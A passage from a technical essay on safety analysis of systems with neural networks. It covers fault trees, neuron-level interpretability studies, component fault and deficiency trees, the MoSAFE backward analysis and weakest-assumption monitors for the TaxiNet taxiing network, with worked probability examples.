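A NOT block turns a false negative into a false positive and vice versa. With the rules for OR and AND from the patent, the formula for braking without an obstacle becomes

false positive = left false positive OR (left false negative AND right false positive)

When there is no obstacle, the left sensor cannot miss one, so the part in brackets never applies. In reality, a false alarm from the right sensor alone also makes the car brake. Simplifying the chart to "left OR right" before generating the fault tree removes the error here, but the program would have to include that step.

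### Neurons with one main job

Interpretability researchers long doubted that single neurons could serve as blocks, because a neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the network's activity in cleaner units. Those units belong to an approximation of the network, so this approach has the same problem as imitation.

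Several recent studies return to using neurons as the units of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations based on neurons need no more units than those based on autoencoder features. They used this result to trace circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together produce a behaviour.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the boldest case, though it presents its thesis as a working hypothesis. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity the auditor includes. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1,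 an older image model, with modern architectural improvements. The share of easily understood neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

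An example from Shone and Dunlap shows why a block needs defined inputs as well as outputs. A neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron's contribution is clear, but a propagation rule would still have to list two unrelated sets of causes, and an automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that many neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong, so no single block is responsible for a fact.

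*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a written description of a neuron can predict in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activity with activity simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. This is impressive for a sentence or two of English, but less reliable than a function chart, where an OR block always does what its description says.

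Tigges and colleagues also zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Within each of the four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per word. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per word as the smallest. A fault tree would need a rule for each of these neurons. A small rise in average error can also hide large errors in the few rare situations that a safety analyst cares about. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions how far the neuron findings hold beyond the prompts tested.

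Explaining most of the neurons may not be enough. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so if the analyst could not explain 3 per cent of them, nine would need the worst-case rule. A neuron in the first layer receives every input, and its output can affect everything after it. One unexplained neuron in that layer could make the worst-case rule apply to the whole network again, even if the analyst understood the other 299. Bounds on the size of its contribution might show that the neuron is harmless, but computing them means returning to network verifiers.

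These studies concern language and image models, so it is unclear how well their results carry over to controllers. A controller's neurons may represent quantities that have no common name, such as closing speed minus a third of the distance. However, a small controller has far fewer neurons to examine, and engineers can describe most of its inputs in physical units.

Interest in complete decompositions may also be declining. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted much of its effort from that goal to nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. An investigator can explain one incident using only the parts of the network that were involved, but an analyst building a fault tree has to account for incidents that have not happened yet.

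### Attention layers and other architectural parts

Networks come with some ready-made parts. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, consists of repeated layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part lets each position in the input draw on information from other positions, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Developers know exactly how these parts connect, which makes them obvious candidates for the blocks of a component fault tree.

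*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents a Fault Propagation Graph, which maps how errors can spread through a transformer. Its nodes are parts of the architecture, and its arrows follow the equations that connect them. For example, if the calculation that prepares the inputs to attention is wrong, the error can reach the attention scores, then the attention weights, and then the rest of the layer. The graph also marks operations that can dampen an error.

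To a safety engineer, a function has a job that someone can check from outside, such as "release the doors only below 3 km/h". An attention layer doesn't fit this definition, because the same layer might help to find pedestrians, read signs and estimate distances, and its equations are the same whatever the network has learned. If engineers rebuilt networks A and B as transformers with the same layout, both would have the same Fault Propagation Graph, although only one can brake with a blind left sensor. The graph's arrows show that an error *can* travel from one part to the next, but not which combinations of errors matter, so a fault tree drawn from them would contain only OR gates.

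Jahan and colleagues built the graph to help developers find programming and training faults. They introduced such faults into seven transformer models, for instance by inverting the mask that marks which positions attention should ignore, and compared each faulty model with a clean one trained in the same way. They treated every clean model as correct, however many sentences it misclassified. Under this definition, a transformer that brakes for shadows because its training data contained too few of them would also count as correct.

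The researchers kept a fault only if it produced a statistically detectable change in the model's overall performance. For the models that generate text, this left 1,180 of 2,141 faults. Some of the 961 discarded faults may have had no effect, but others could easily have spoiled one rare kind of decision.

The method works well for its intended purpose. Its diagnostic program detected faults with an F1 score of 0.83 to 0.91. This score reflects both missed faults and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The program also raised the share of correct repairs chosen by 21 developers from 57 to 83 per cent.

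A safety analyst could draw basic events from the catalogue of 45 root causes behind these experiments. ArChes has none for mistakes inside the software, and "inverted attention mask" or "outdated entry in the attention cache" would be reasonable ones for a transformer controller. The benchmark doesn't provide probabilities for these events, because the researchers chose to make half of its examples faulty.

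## Treating the network as one component with known weaknesses

An analyst can also treat the network as one component and list the ways it is known to go wrong. Basic events for hardware work the same way. In the two-processor example, the power supply has the event "supply breaks down", and the tree does not model its transistors. Zeller's component fault and deficiency tree (CFDT) extends the component fault tree so that an element can include a learned component's weaknesses alongside its ordinary failures.

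### What the extended tree adds

Siemens' patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), defines each element as a tuple:

CFDT = (IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C)

| Part | Meaning | Example for a network that reads road signs |
|---|---|---|
| IFM | input failure modes | no image arrives |
| OFM | output failure modes | stop sign missed |
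| B | basic events | processor breaks down |
| D | deficiencies | network misreads a sign covered in stickers |
| M | mitigation measures | a monitor that rejects doubtful results |
| G | gates | AND, OR |
| SubCFDT | smaller elements nested inside this one | an element for image preprocessing |
| C | connections between all of these | from a deficiency to an OR gate |

Ordinary component fault trees have everything here except D and M, so a team can keep its existing elements and leave those two sets empty. Connections can lead out of a deficiency but not into one. As with a basic event, the analyst does not trace the causes of a deficiency any further. Each deficiency includes both the weakness and the condition that triggers it.

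In the patent's sample element, an OR gate joins a hardware failure and a deficiency of the machine learning algorithm. An AND gate then joins the result to a mitigation, a check on the network's robustness while the system runs. For the AND gate to make sense, the mitigation event has to mean that the check fails:

wrong output = (hardware failure OR deficiency) AND check fails

This formula assumes that the check also catches hardware failures. If it catches only the network's mistakes, or if it runs on the processor that has just failed, the formula should be:

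wrong output = hardware failure OR (deficiency AND check fails)

Suppose the hardware fails with probability 0.0001, the deficiency occurs with probability 0.01, and the check misses one problem in a hundred. The sample formula gives about 0.0001 and the corrected one about 0.0002. In the corrected tree, the hardware failure is also a single point of failure, which the sample formula does not show.

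The patent describes several analyses of the finished tree, including a table of all deficiencies, their effects and any measures against them. Another analysis calculates the remaining risk from the probability of each deficiency and the "diagnostic coverage" of each measure, meaning the share of problems that the measure catches. For the check in the example, this is 99 per cent.

The method has only two steps, despite the word "generating" in the paper's title. The first models the system as a CFDT, and the second outputs that CFDT. People choose the events and gates themselves, whereas ArChes derives its gates from a function chart.

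### A missed stop sign

The patent's use case is a network that has to identify stop signs. The patent treats a misclassified sign as a deficiency of the algorithm, not a failure of the system. It suggests adding training images of the kind that causes mistakes, or installing a second camera.

To turn this into a tree, suppose that the following events can make the car miss a stop sign:

| Event | Kind | Probability per sign |
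|---|---|---|
| H: processor running the network breaks down | basic event | 0.00001 |
| C: camera breaks down | basic event | 0.0001 |
| G: network misreads the sign because of glare in the camera | deficiency | 0.01 |
| S: network misreads the sign because of stickers on it | deficiency | 0.001 |

With one camera, the formula is

sign missed = H OR C OR G OR S

There are four minimal cut sets with one event each, and the car misses about 1.1 per cent of signs.

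Now add a second camera. The same network examines both images, and the car stops if it finds the sign in either. A broken camera or glare spoils one image, but the stickers are in both:

sign missed = H OR S OR ((C1 OR G1) AND (C2 OR G2))

The minimal cut sets are {H}, {S}, {C1, C2}, {C1, G2}, {G1, C2} and {G1, G2}. If the events are independent, the probability falls to about 0.0011, a tenth of what it was. Stickers now account for 90 per cent of the risk, so a third camera would hardly help.

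An analyst who used one element twice, with a separate sticker event in each copy, would get 0.00013, about an eighth of the correct value. To handle this, the patent allows for "common cause deficiencies", analogous to common cause failures in hardware. Someone still has to notice that a sticker appears in both images, whereas glare may appear in only one.

More training data is harder to fit into the tree. The patent lists it as a mitigation measure, so an analyst could put it under the AND gate as "S AND retraining did not help". The single event {S} would then become a pair, so stickers would no longer look like a single point of failure. But if the retrained network still misreads a sign, no other part of the car catches the mistake. It would be better to leave {S} as it is and lower its probability once tests show an improvement.

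### The PANORover

Siemens tried the method on a self-driving toy vehicle. *PANORover*, by Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, describes an early version that a person drives by remote control. If the rover detects an obstacle, it overrides the driver and slows down or brakes. One of its two control units runs the motors and reads infrared distance sensors at the front and back. The other runs a neural network on camera images, merges the results with the distance readings and plans the reaction.

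At that stage, the engineers put failures and functional insufficiencies into ordinary component fault trees. This worked because a deficiency behaves exactly like a basic event in a Boolean formula. The later extension lets a program list the deficiencies separately and find the ones with no measure against them, but for the same reason it adds no logical power.

The rover in the 2023 case study had ultrasonic sensors and detected pedestrians with YOLO, a widely used object detection network. Zeller analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. The rover's architecture was already in Capella, a modelling tool for systems engineers. Zeller added a view for CFDTs and gave each physical component its own element, from the actuators back to the sensors. He then looked for combinations of failures and deficiencies that lead to either hazard, without using probabilities.

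Both hazards need attention because sensor fusion, the step that merges the two sources, can protect against one better than the other. If the rover brakes on a report from either source, as the radio-controlled car does, it is better protected against collisions than against unintended stops. Requiring both sources to agree would reverse this.

According to the early description of the rover, the camera is there partly to detect distant objects that the infrared sensors can hardly pick up. If the same is true of the ultrasonic sensors, the network is a single point of failure for a distant pedestrian. An AND gate in the fusion element would hide this, as the ArChes rule for an OR block does when its two inputs carry different information. Zeller lists a related open point, which is that different operating scenarios can have different hazards and causes. A CFDT can have several top events,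 but each one makes the model more complex.

He found the cut sets useful mainly for showing where a mitigation is missing and for giving reviewers a starting point. He also found it useful to keep the tree in the same model as the architecture, which keeps the two consistent, and to let different experts write different elements. Some elements can be detailed and others coarse. These are one engineer's judgements about his own method, and a toy vehicle is a fairly easy test, but they agree with what users of ordinary component fault trees report.

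Zeller also doubts whether an insufficiency and its triggering condition should always form one event. The stop-sign example supports him. Suppose the sun is low at 2 per cent of stop signs, and the network then misreads each camera's image half the time. Each camera's glare deficiency still has probability 0.01, but the two now occur together with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 instead of 0.0001. The car therefore misses 0.6 per cent of signs instead of 0.11 per cent. The analyst can account for this by drawing "low sun" as a separate event connected to both cameras.

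### safe.trAIn

Zeller said he would next use CFDTs in safe.trAIn, a German project with 16 partners and a budget of €23 million that ran from 2022 to 2024. The project aimed to show how to certify a driverless regional train that uses a neural network to detect obstacles on the track.

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) presents the project's main results and does not mention CFDTs. Its safety argument starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate data labels and lack of robustness. For each concern, the developers set requirements and collect evidence that they have dealt with it. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through three of these concerns for the train, including the use of synthetic data.

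The project could not demonstrate this for four of the concerns:

- synthetic training data may differ from real data
- the network may be unreliable in unusual situations
- the developers need to manage several kinds of uncertainty, which the project did not address
- the data may change after the train enters service, and the project did not apply the available monitoring methods to its train

These gaps would matter just as much for a CFDT, because an analyst who cannot identify the unusual situations in which the network fails cannot write deficiencies for them.

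Concerns have to be turned into events before they can go into a fault tree. "Inaccurate data labels" describes a problem in development, but a tree needs something that happens on a particular journey, such as "network misses a person lying between the rails". Zeller and Schnitzer say that the effect of a concern on the safety of the whole train is not always clear, so experts have to judge how good is good enough. A tree could help with that judgment because it connects each weakness to a hazard.

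Some of the project's other results could help an analyst write such a tree. *Safe.trAIn*, an article from Fraunhofer IKS, one of the research institutes involved, mentions ScrutinAI, a tool that helps people find systematic weaknesses in a network. The analyst could enter those weaknesses in the tree as deficiencies. The institute also developed PROWL, which detects objects outside the conditions the system was designed for and could serve as a mitigation.

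### Putting probabilities on deficiencies

Zeller suggested making up for the missing probabilities with Bayesian networks, which store the probability of each event given its direct causes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting experts decide what causes what but learning the probabilities from data, since experts' estimates of them are prone to bias.

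*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) does this for a neural network that detects vehicles from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The data were about 20,000 labelled examples, mostly from European highways. Probabilities are calculated by counting. For example, if 500 of the vehicles were largely hidden and the network missed 100 of them, it misses such vehicles with probability 0.2. The deficiency "vehicle hidden and therefore missed" would have probability 100/20,000 = 0.005 per vehicle, provided that the network would have detected those 100 vehicles in plain view.

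Counting examples works for common triggering conditions, but less well for rare ones. A condition that affects one vehicle in a million has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing at all in 20,000 examples.

Probabilities from a Bayesian network also need careful reading. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) converted a fault tree for failed object detection into a Bayesian network. The network gave posterior probabilities of 45.76 per cent for adverse weather and 58.72 per cent for occlusion, where something hides the object. Each figure is the chance that the condition was present, given that detection failed. The two add up to more than 100 per cent because both conditions can be present at once.

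Such figures help engineers decide what to fix, but they are not the probabilities required for a CFDT. If detection fails for one object in 1,000, the event "detection fails in adverse weather" has probability 0.001 × 0.4576, or about 0.00046. This is probably still too high for a weather deficiency, since some of those failures would have happened in good weather too.

When data are scarce, an analyst can still carry the uncertainty through the tree by using ranges of probabilities. If a deficiency has a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and its mitigation fails between 10 and 30 per cent of the time, the probability of both is between 0.0001 and 0.003. This thirtyfold range may be too wide to show that the system meets a target, but a single number would hide the uncertainty.

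### Fuzzy cause trees

Some triggering conditions are also awkward to treat as events that either happen or do not. Rain can be light or heavy, and a sign can be slightly or almost completely hidden. If a fault tree defines heavy rain as more than 10 millimetres an hour, it treats 9.9 and 10.1 millimetres as different situations.

*SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (Herd, Kreutz and Trapp, 2025) instead uses fuzzy logic to connect triggering conditions with a system's insufficiencies. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. "The rain is heavy" might be true to degree 0.7 and "the sign is hidden" to degree 0.4. In the most common version, AND takes the smaller value and OR takes the larger, so "the rain is heavy and the sign is hidden" is true to degree 0.4. Small changes in the weather then cause small changes in the result. The method also identifies the most critical paths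 through the tree to show engineers where to intervene.

A degree of truth of 0.7 measures how well today's rain fits the word "heavy". It is not a probability, so an analyst cannot compare the result with a limit on failures per hour. Fraunhofer IKS's *Fuzzy Cause Tree* suggests combining the method with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation for many randomly chosen conditions. If the simulated rain were as frequent and as heavy as real rain, an analyst could count how often the result exceeds a chosen level. That frequency would be closer to a probability, but someone would still have to justify the level.

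Herd and colleagues argue that their method suits interrelated conditions better than fault trees or Bayesian networks do, and illustrate it with a running example. The method seems most useful for ranking known conditions early in a project. Like a CFDT, it needs a list of causes to start from.

### Weaknesses that nobody has listed

The tree has no event for a weakness that nobody has thought of. The probability of the top event therefore does not account for it, and the table of deficiencies can list a measure for every entry while the network remains unprotected against it.

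Wan (2025) writes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Structured searches can produce long lists, such as the 84 pairs of performance limitations and triggering conditions that *AV-SLAF* (2025) identified for autonomous vehicles in ports. However, the number of pairs found does not indicate how many are missing.

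Recorded data can reveal some of the missing conditions. Adee and colleagues started with conditions that experts had named, such as occlusion and reflection, and learned how often the network missed vehicles under each combination. They then looked for scenes with too many surprising results. With a 5 per cent threshold, for instance, their program flags a scene of 40 vehicles if more than two results would rank among the rarest 5 per cent in the training data.

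Experts examine the flagged scenes and either attribute the results to chance or propose a new condition, such as dense traffic or cars loaded on a trailer. They add any new condition to the model and repeat the test. A drop in the number of surprising scenes supports the proposal, but the experts can still reject it. The same test can show that a condition from the original list makes no difference.

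This is better than relying on the experts' imagination, but it can find only conditions that are in the recordings. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) concludes that, for vehicles on open roads, engineers can never rule out the existence of conditions they know nothing about. New conditions also emerge over time, but engineers usually treat a safety model as finished once they have built it.

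An analyst could add a catch-all event for failures that the listed deficiencies don't explain. Suppose the network misses 12 of 10,000 stop signs in a test and the listed deficiencies explain nine. The other three give an event "missed for an unknown reason" with an estimated probability of 0.0003. Because the estimate is based on only three cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.00006 to 0.0009. Since nobody knows the cause, the analyst should assume that it affects both cameras and treat the event as a single point of failure. The estimate applies only if the test resembles the roads where the car will drive.

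One defense of a CFDT is that it requires nothing unusual. Experts supply the basic events for hardware too, and ArChes and the generator for the fire detectors also leave such events to engineers. Component fault trees are meant to allow different levels of detail, so it is not a flaw that the network has a coarse element while the brakes have a detailed one.

The comparison with hardware is fair for the form of the tree but weaker for its content. Engineers can observe thousands of identical power supplies over many years and reuse what they learn in the next product. Retraining a network, however, can remove some weaknesses and introduce others, so the old list of deficiencies may no longer fit. The method has no step for updating the tree when the weights change.

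Deficiencies also do not replace propagation rules. Networks A and B in the radio-controlled car could have the same deficiencies, but the analyst would still have to write a rule for what happens when the left sensor fails. Someone who knows only that the designers installed two sensors for redundancy would probably write "both sensors miss it" for both networks. Network B ignores the right sensor, so that rule would record a single point of failure, the left sensor, as a failure that requires both sensors to miss.

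## Working backwards from system hazards to requirements on the network

In the example with an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the limits of 4 and 6 m/s² on the brake command followed from the positions of the two cars and the laws of motion, so nobody had to specify what the network should do or look inside it. Two methods turn this kind of calculation into a procedure. In both, the analyst models everything around the network but not the network itself, then works back from a hazard to the network outputs that could cause it.

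### How long braking can fail

Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima developed MoSAFE to carry out the analyses specified in ISO 21448 for automated driving. The analyst starts with a small model of one driving scene, which includes the car's motion and a driving policy, a rule for how hard the car should brake. The analyst then adds a switch that makes the car misbehave, and calculates how much misbehaviour it takes to cause a crash.

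In the main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The policy brakes at a comfortable 1 m/s², which stops the car after 15 seconds and 112.5 metres, 5 metres short of the vehicle. If the car comes too close too fast, the policy brakes harder, up to 8 m/s². The switch interrupts the braking, and while it is on, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² as if the road were clear, or holds its speed if already at 15 m/s.

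The shortest interruption that can lead to a collision lasts 1.97 seconds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave out the derivation, but a short calculation gives the same figure:

- While it brakes as planned, a car at speed v is v²/2 + 5 metres from the obstacle.
- An interruption of t seconds raises its speed to v + t and uses up vt + t²/2 metres.
- At 8 m/s², the car then needs (v + t)²/16 metres to stop.

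The car just touches the obstacle if the distance it needs to stop equals the distance left, which gives t = (4/3)√(v² + 5) − v. The smallest value of t is 1.97 seconds, when v is about 2.5 m/s. The worst moment for an interruption is therefore when the car has almost stopped and is 8 metres from the obstacle. At 10 m/s, the interruption would have to last 3.7 seconds for the car to touch the obstacle.

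Czarnecki and Kuwajima also use a theorem that one long interruption is always at least as bad as several short ones with the same total length. In one of their runs, interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds end in a crash at 6 m/s, and a single well-timed interruption of 2.39 seconds has the same result. The analyst can therefore ignore the many ways of spreading out an interruption and look only at the total:

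| Total interruption | Worst possible impact speed | Severity class in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| less than 1.97 s | no collision | none |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 (lowest) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 15 m/s | S3 (highest) |

The approach has 150 time steps of 0.1 seconds each. It takes at least 19 steps of interrupted braking to cause a collision, and at least 36 to cause one in class S3.

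The same model can show that a deviation is harmless. If the car always brakes 14 per cent less than the policy commands, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the policy commands harder braking as the gap shrinks. Even a 50 per cent shortfall uses up less than 2 of the 5 spare metres. A generator such as ArChes would assign both cases the failure mode "too low".

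### From the brakes back to the detector

The analyst next traces the interruption back through the car's software. A detector, usually a neural network, looks for vehicles in each frame from a camera or laser scanner. A tracker, which is ordinary software, combines the detector's outputs over time and gives the policy the distance to the vehicle. For each component, the analyst looks for the weakest precondition of the bad output, which is the set of all input sequences that produce it.

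This is easy for the policy, which stops braking whenever the tracker reports no vehicle, so each step without a report causes one step of interrupted braking. It is harder for the tracker, which keeps a vehicle on record until the detector has missed it for several frames in a row. The tracker therefore hides some missed detections but never adds any. The exact set of harmful sequences is awkward to write down, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace it with the larger set of all sequences with at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames. This set includes every harmful sequence, but also some harmless ones, such as one in which the detector misses every third frame and the tracker bridges every gap.

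The result is a small fault tree, here from top to bottom:

- braking interrupted in at least 19 of 150 steps
- tracker reports no vehicle in at least 19 of 150 steps
- detector produces one of the exact sequences that cause this
- detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 frames

The nodes are error patterns rather than single events, and each pattern specifies how many errors occur within a given time. The link to the last node is a logical implication, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw it with a different arrow from the causal links above it. Every harmful sequence belongs to the last pattern, so the probability of that pattern is an upper limit on the probability of the top event.

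Patterns of errors matter because the error rate per frame is a poor measure of the hazard. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle in 5 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of 19 or more misses in 150 frames is about 1 in 5,000. If the detector instead recognises 19 vehicles out of 20 in every frame and never recognises the twentieth, its error rate is the same, but the probability of 19 or more misses is 1 in 20.

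The fault tree needs gates when a component has several inputs. The policy also uses a measurement of the car's own speed, and the braking it demands grows with the square of that speed, so a reading that is 7 per cent low makes the braking about 14 per cent too weak. Hazardous braking can result from too many missed detections alone, a speed reading outside its tolerance alone, or both together. If the two errors are independent, the probabilities of these three cases add up to the result of an OR gate. Even then, a speed reading that is low but within tolerance reduces the car's safety margin, so the analyst has to recalculate the threshold for missed detections.

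Czarnecki and Kuwajima fitted their model's parameters to an automated driving system and checked the model against that system in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe, including nine that the tracker bridges. In the simulator, 23 missed frames at the worst moment caused no collision in 100 runs, 24 caused one in 17 per cent of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The model's limit was lower mainly because they assumed that the car accelerates as hard as it can during the interruption. They suggest using the simulator's limit of 24 missed frames. That limit has weaker support than the model's limit of 16, since 100 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3 per cent.

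### Why the analysis stops at the detector

The backward analysis stops at the neural network, because going further would require the analyst to describe all the images that make the detector miss a vehicle 19 times. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this infeasible, since the network computes a very complex function of thousands of pixels and nobody can inspect its logic as they could a conventional program's. They instead treat the sensor and detector as one random process and estimate the probability of the error pattern by testing. The tests must cover the conditions the car will meet, such as types of vehicle, road layouts and weather, with a separate estimate for each combination.

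Czarnecki and Kuwajima also argue that the analyst doesn't need to find triggering conditions, which are required by ISO 21448 and by component fault and deficiency trees. A detector may miss a car because of the background or because of noise that no one could describe. If tests show that the pattern is rare enough under every combination of conditions, its causes make no difference to the risk. This seems right for a go or no-go decision. It is less helpful to an engineer who has to repair a detector that fails the test, and they accept that knowing the cause would help there.

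*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) provides a way to keep such estimates up to date. It divides the operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy night with little wind, and maintains a failure probability and a measure of uncertainty for each. A new field observation updates only the estimates for situations in which it may have occurred. For a detector trained on road images, the separate estimates exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate hid. However, the method treats failures within a situation as independent, so an analyst could not use its per-frame rates directly as probabilities of a MoSAFE pattern. The analyst would have to count each whole approach to an obstacle as one trial.

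If a network replaces the driving policy, the backward analysis stops one step earlier, at the brake command. "Braking interrupted in at least 19 of 150 steps" is still a usable failure mode, but the number 19 is safe only if the controller otherwise brakes as the policy would, and as hard as 8 m/s² if necessary. The calculation above gives a limit of 1.7 seconds for a controller that never brakes harder than 4 m/s², and 1.3 seconds for one that never exceeds 2 m/s². The analyst would have to either add "brakes too gently after an interruption" as a separate failure mode or set the limit for the gentlest braking the network might produce.

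### The weakest assumption

MoSAFE relies on an engineer to work out each precondition. If the system has a finite number of states, a program can do this.

The idea grew out of work on contracts. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed giving a neural network a contract, as other components have, and tried to derive one from the network itself. In a network for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system, they found 125 regions of the input space where it provably always gives the right advice, and 52 more where it never gives a particular kind of wrong advice. They did not settle how such contracts relate to the safety of the whole aircraft.

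Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from the other side. They derive the contract that the rest of the system needs. Let M be the conventional part of the system and P the safety property. The weakest assumption A is defined by the following condition, for every component N that could be connected to M:

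M and N together satisfy P if and only if N satisfies A.

The "if" makes the assumption sufficient for safety, and the "only if" makes it no stricter than necessary, since any component that breaks it can lead to a violation. Contract-based tree generation needs a contract for every component, and this assumption can provide one for a component that has none.

The program builds the assumption as follows:

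1. It joins the models of the conventional components and lets the network's output take any value at any time. The joint model enters an error state when it violates the safety property.
2. It hides all signals that the assumption should not mention.
3. It works back from the error state. If the model can pass from some state to an error without another output from the network, that state counts as an error too, because the network can no longer prevent the violation.
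4. It merges states that the visible signals cannot distinguish. If one of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
5. It permits all sequences of signals that the model can never produce, since they do no harm.
6. It deletes the error state and every step that leads to it. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues apply this to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to the line. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

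In the simplest model, the aircraft is at the left edge, in the centre or at the right edge, and heading left, straight or right. The joint model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states, and the weakest assumption on the network has seven states. With 101 positions instead of three, the joint model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The program took 81.5 seconds on a laptop for this larger model.

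Păsăreanu and colleagues generate two versions of the assumption. An engineer can read requirements for testing from the one that mentions both the aircraft's true state and the network's estimate. For example, if the aircraft is at the right edge and heading further right, the only acceptable estimates are the three, out of nine, that make the controller steer left. The requirements still allow many wrong estimates. Starting in the centre and heading straight, the aircraft can reach seven of the nine states, and the network can give eight wrong estimates in each, or 56 in total. Going through the printed model shows that 24 of these lead to an error and 32 do not. An ordinary accuracy score would count all 56 as mistakes.

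The other version uses only the estimates, because the true state is unavailable during taxiing. It can serve as a monitor that stops the system when the estimates break the assumption. Its seven states match the seven that the aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor works out where the aircraft must be from the commands that the estimates have caused.

This works only as long as the aircraft moves exactly as modelled. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and the controller commands it to go straight, but a gust turns it to the right and carries it to the right edge. The monitor still records it as in the centre, where every command is safe. If TaxiNet now makes the same mistake, the controller commands straight again, the aircraft leaves the taxiway, and the monitor does not intervene.

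To find out how often the monitor would stop the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and added them to the model. They used a probabilistic model checker to confirm that the modelled system, with the monitor, never violates the safety properties. The monitor keeps it safe by stopping the aircraft when the network breaks the assumption. The probability that this happens tends to 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

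Their published error rates suggest that it may often be sooner. The network gives a harmful estimate about 26 per cent of the time at the right edge heading right, but only 3 per cent of the time in the mirror-image state on the left. From the centre, where no single estimate is harmful, the monitor would stop the aircraft by the second decision in about 8 per cent of runs. Figures like these are more useful for a fault tree than overall accuracy, because each one applies to a particular harmful output in a particular state.

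### The harmful commands of a learned controller

TaxiNet is a perception network whose output goes to a conventional controller. If a learned controller replaced both and turned the camera image directly into a command, the boundary of the analysis would move to the command, and only the model of the aircraft's motion would remain outside the network.

In the motion model that Păsăreanu and colleagues print, each of the nine states can be combined with each of the three commands. Ten of these 27 pairs lead directly to an error:

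| Position | Heading | Harmful commands | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| left edge | left | straight, left | right |
| left edge | straight | left | straight, right |
| left edge | right | right | straight, left |
| centre | left | left | straight, right |
| centre | straight | none | all |
| centre | right | right | straight, left |
| right edge | left | left | straight, right |
| right edge | straight | right | straight, left |
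| right edge | right | straight, right | left |

Every state has at least one safe command, and every safe command leads to another state in the table. A controller that never gives one of the ten harmful commands therefore never causes an error, while giving one in a state the aircraft has reached causes an error immediately. The table is thus the weakest assumption on the controller. If the aircraft starts in the centre heading straight, it never reaches the left edge heading right or the right edge heading left. This leaves 21 pairs of states and commands, of which eight are harmful. The error model that Păsăreanu and colleagues generated for the perception network forbids the estimates that cause exactly these eight.

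The ten pairs can serve as the output failure modes of the learned controller. Grouped by consequence, they give two:

- Turns too far: the command is left when the aircraft is already heading left, or right when it is already heading right (six pairs).
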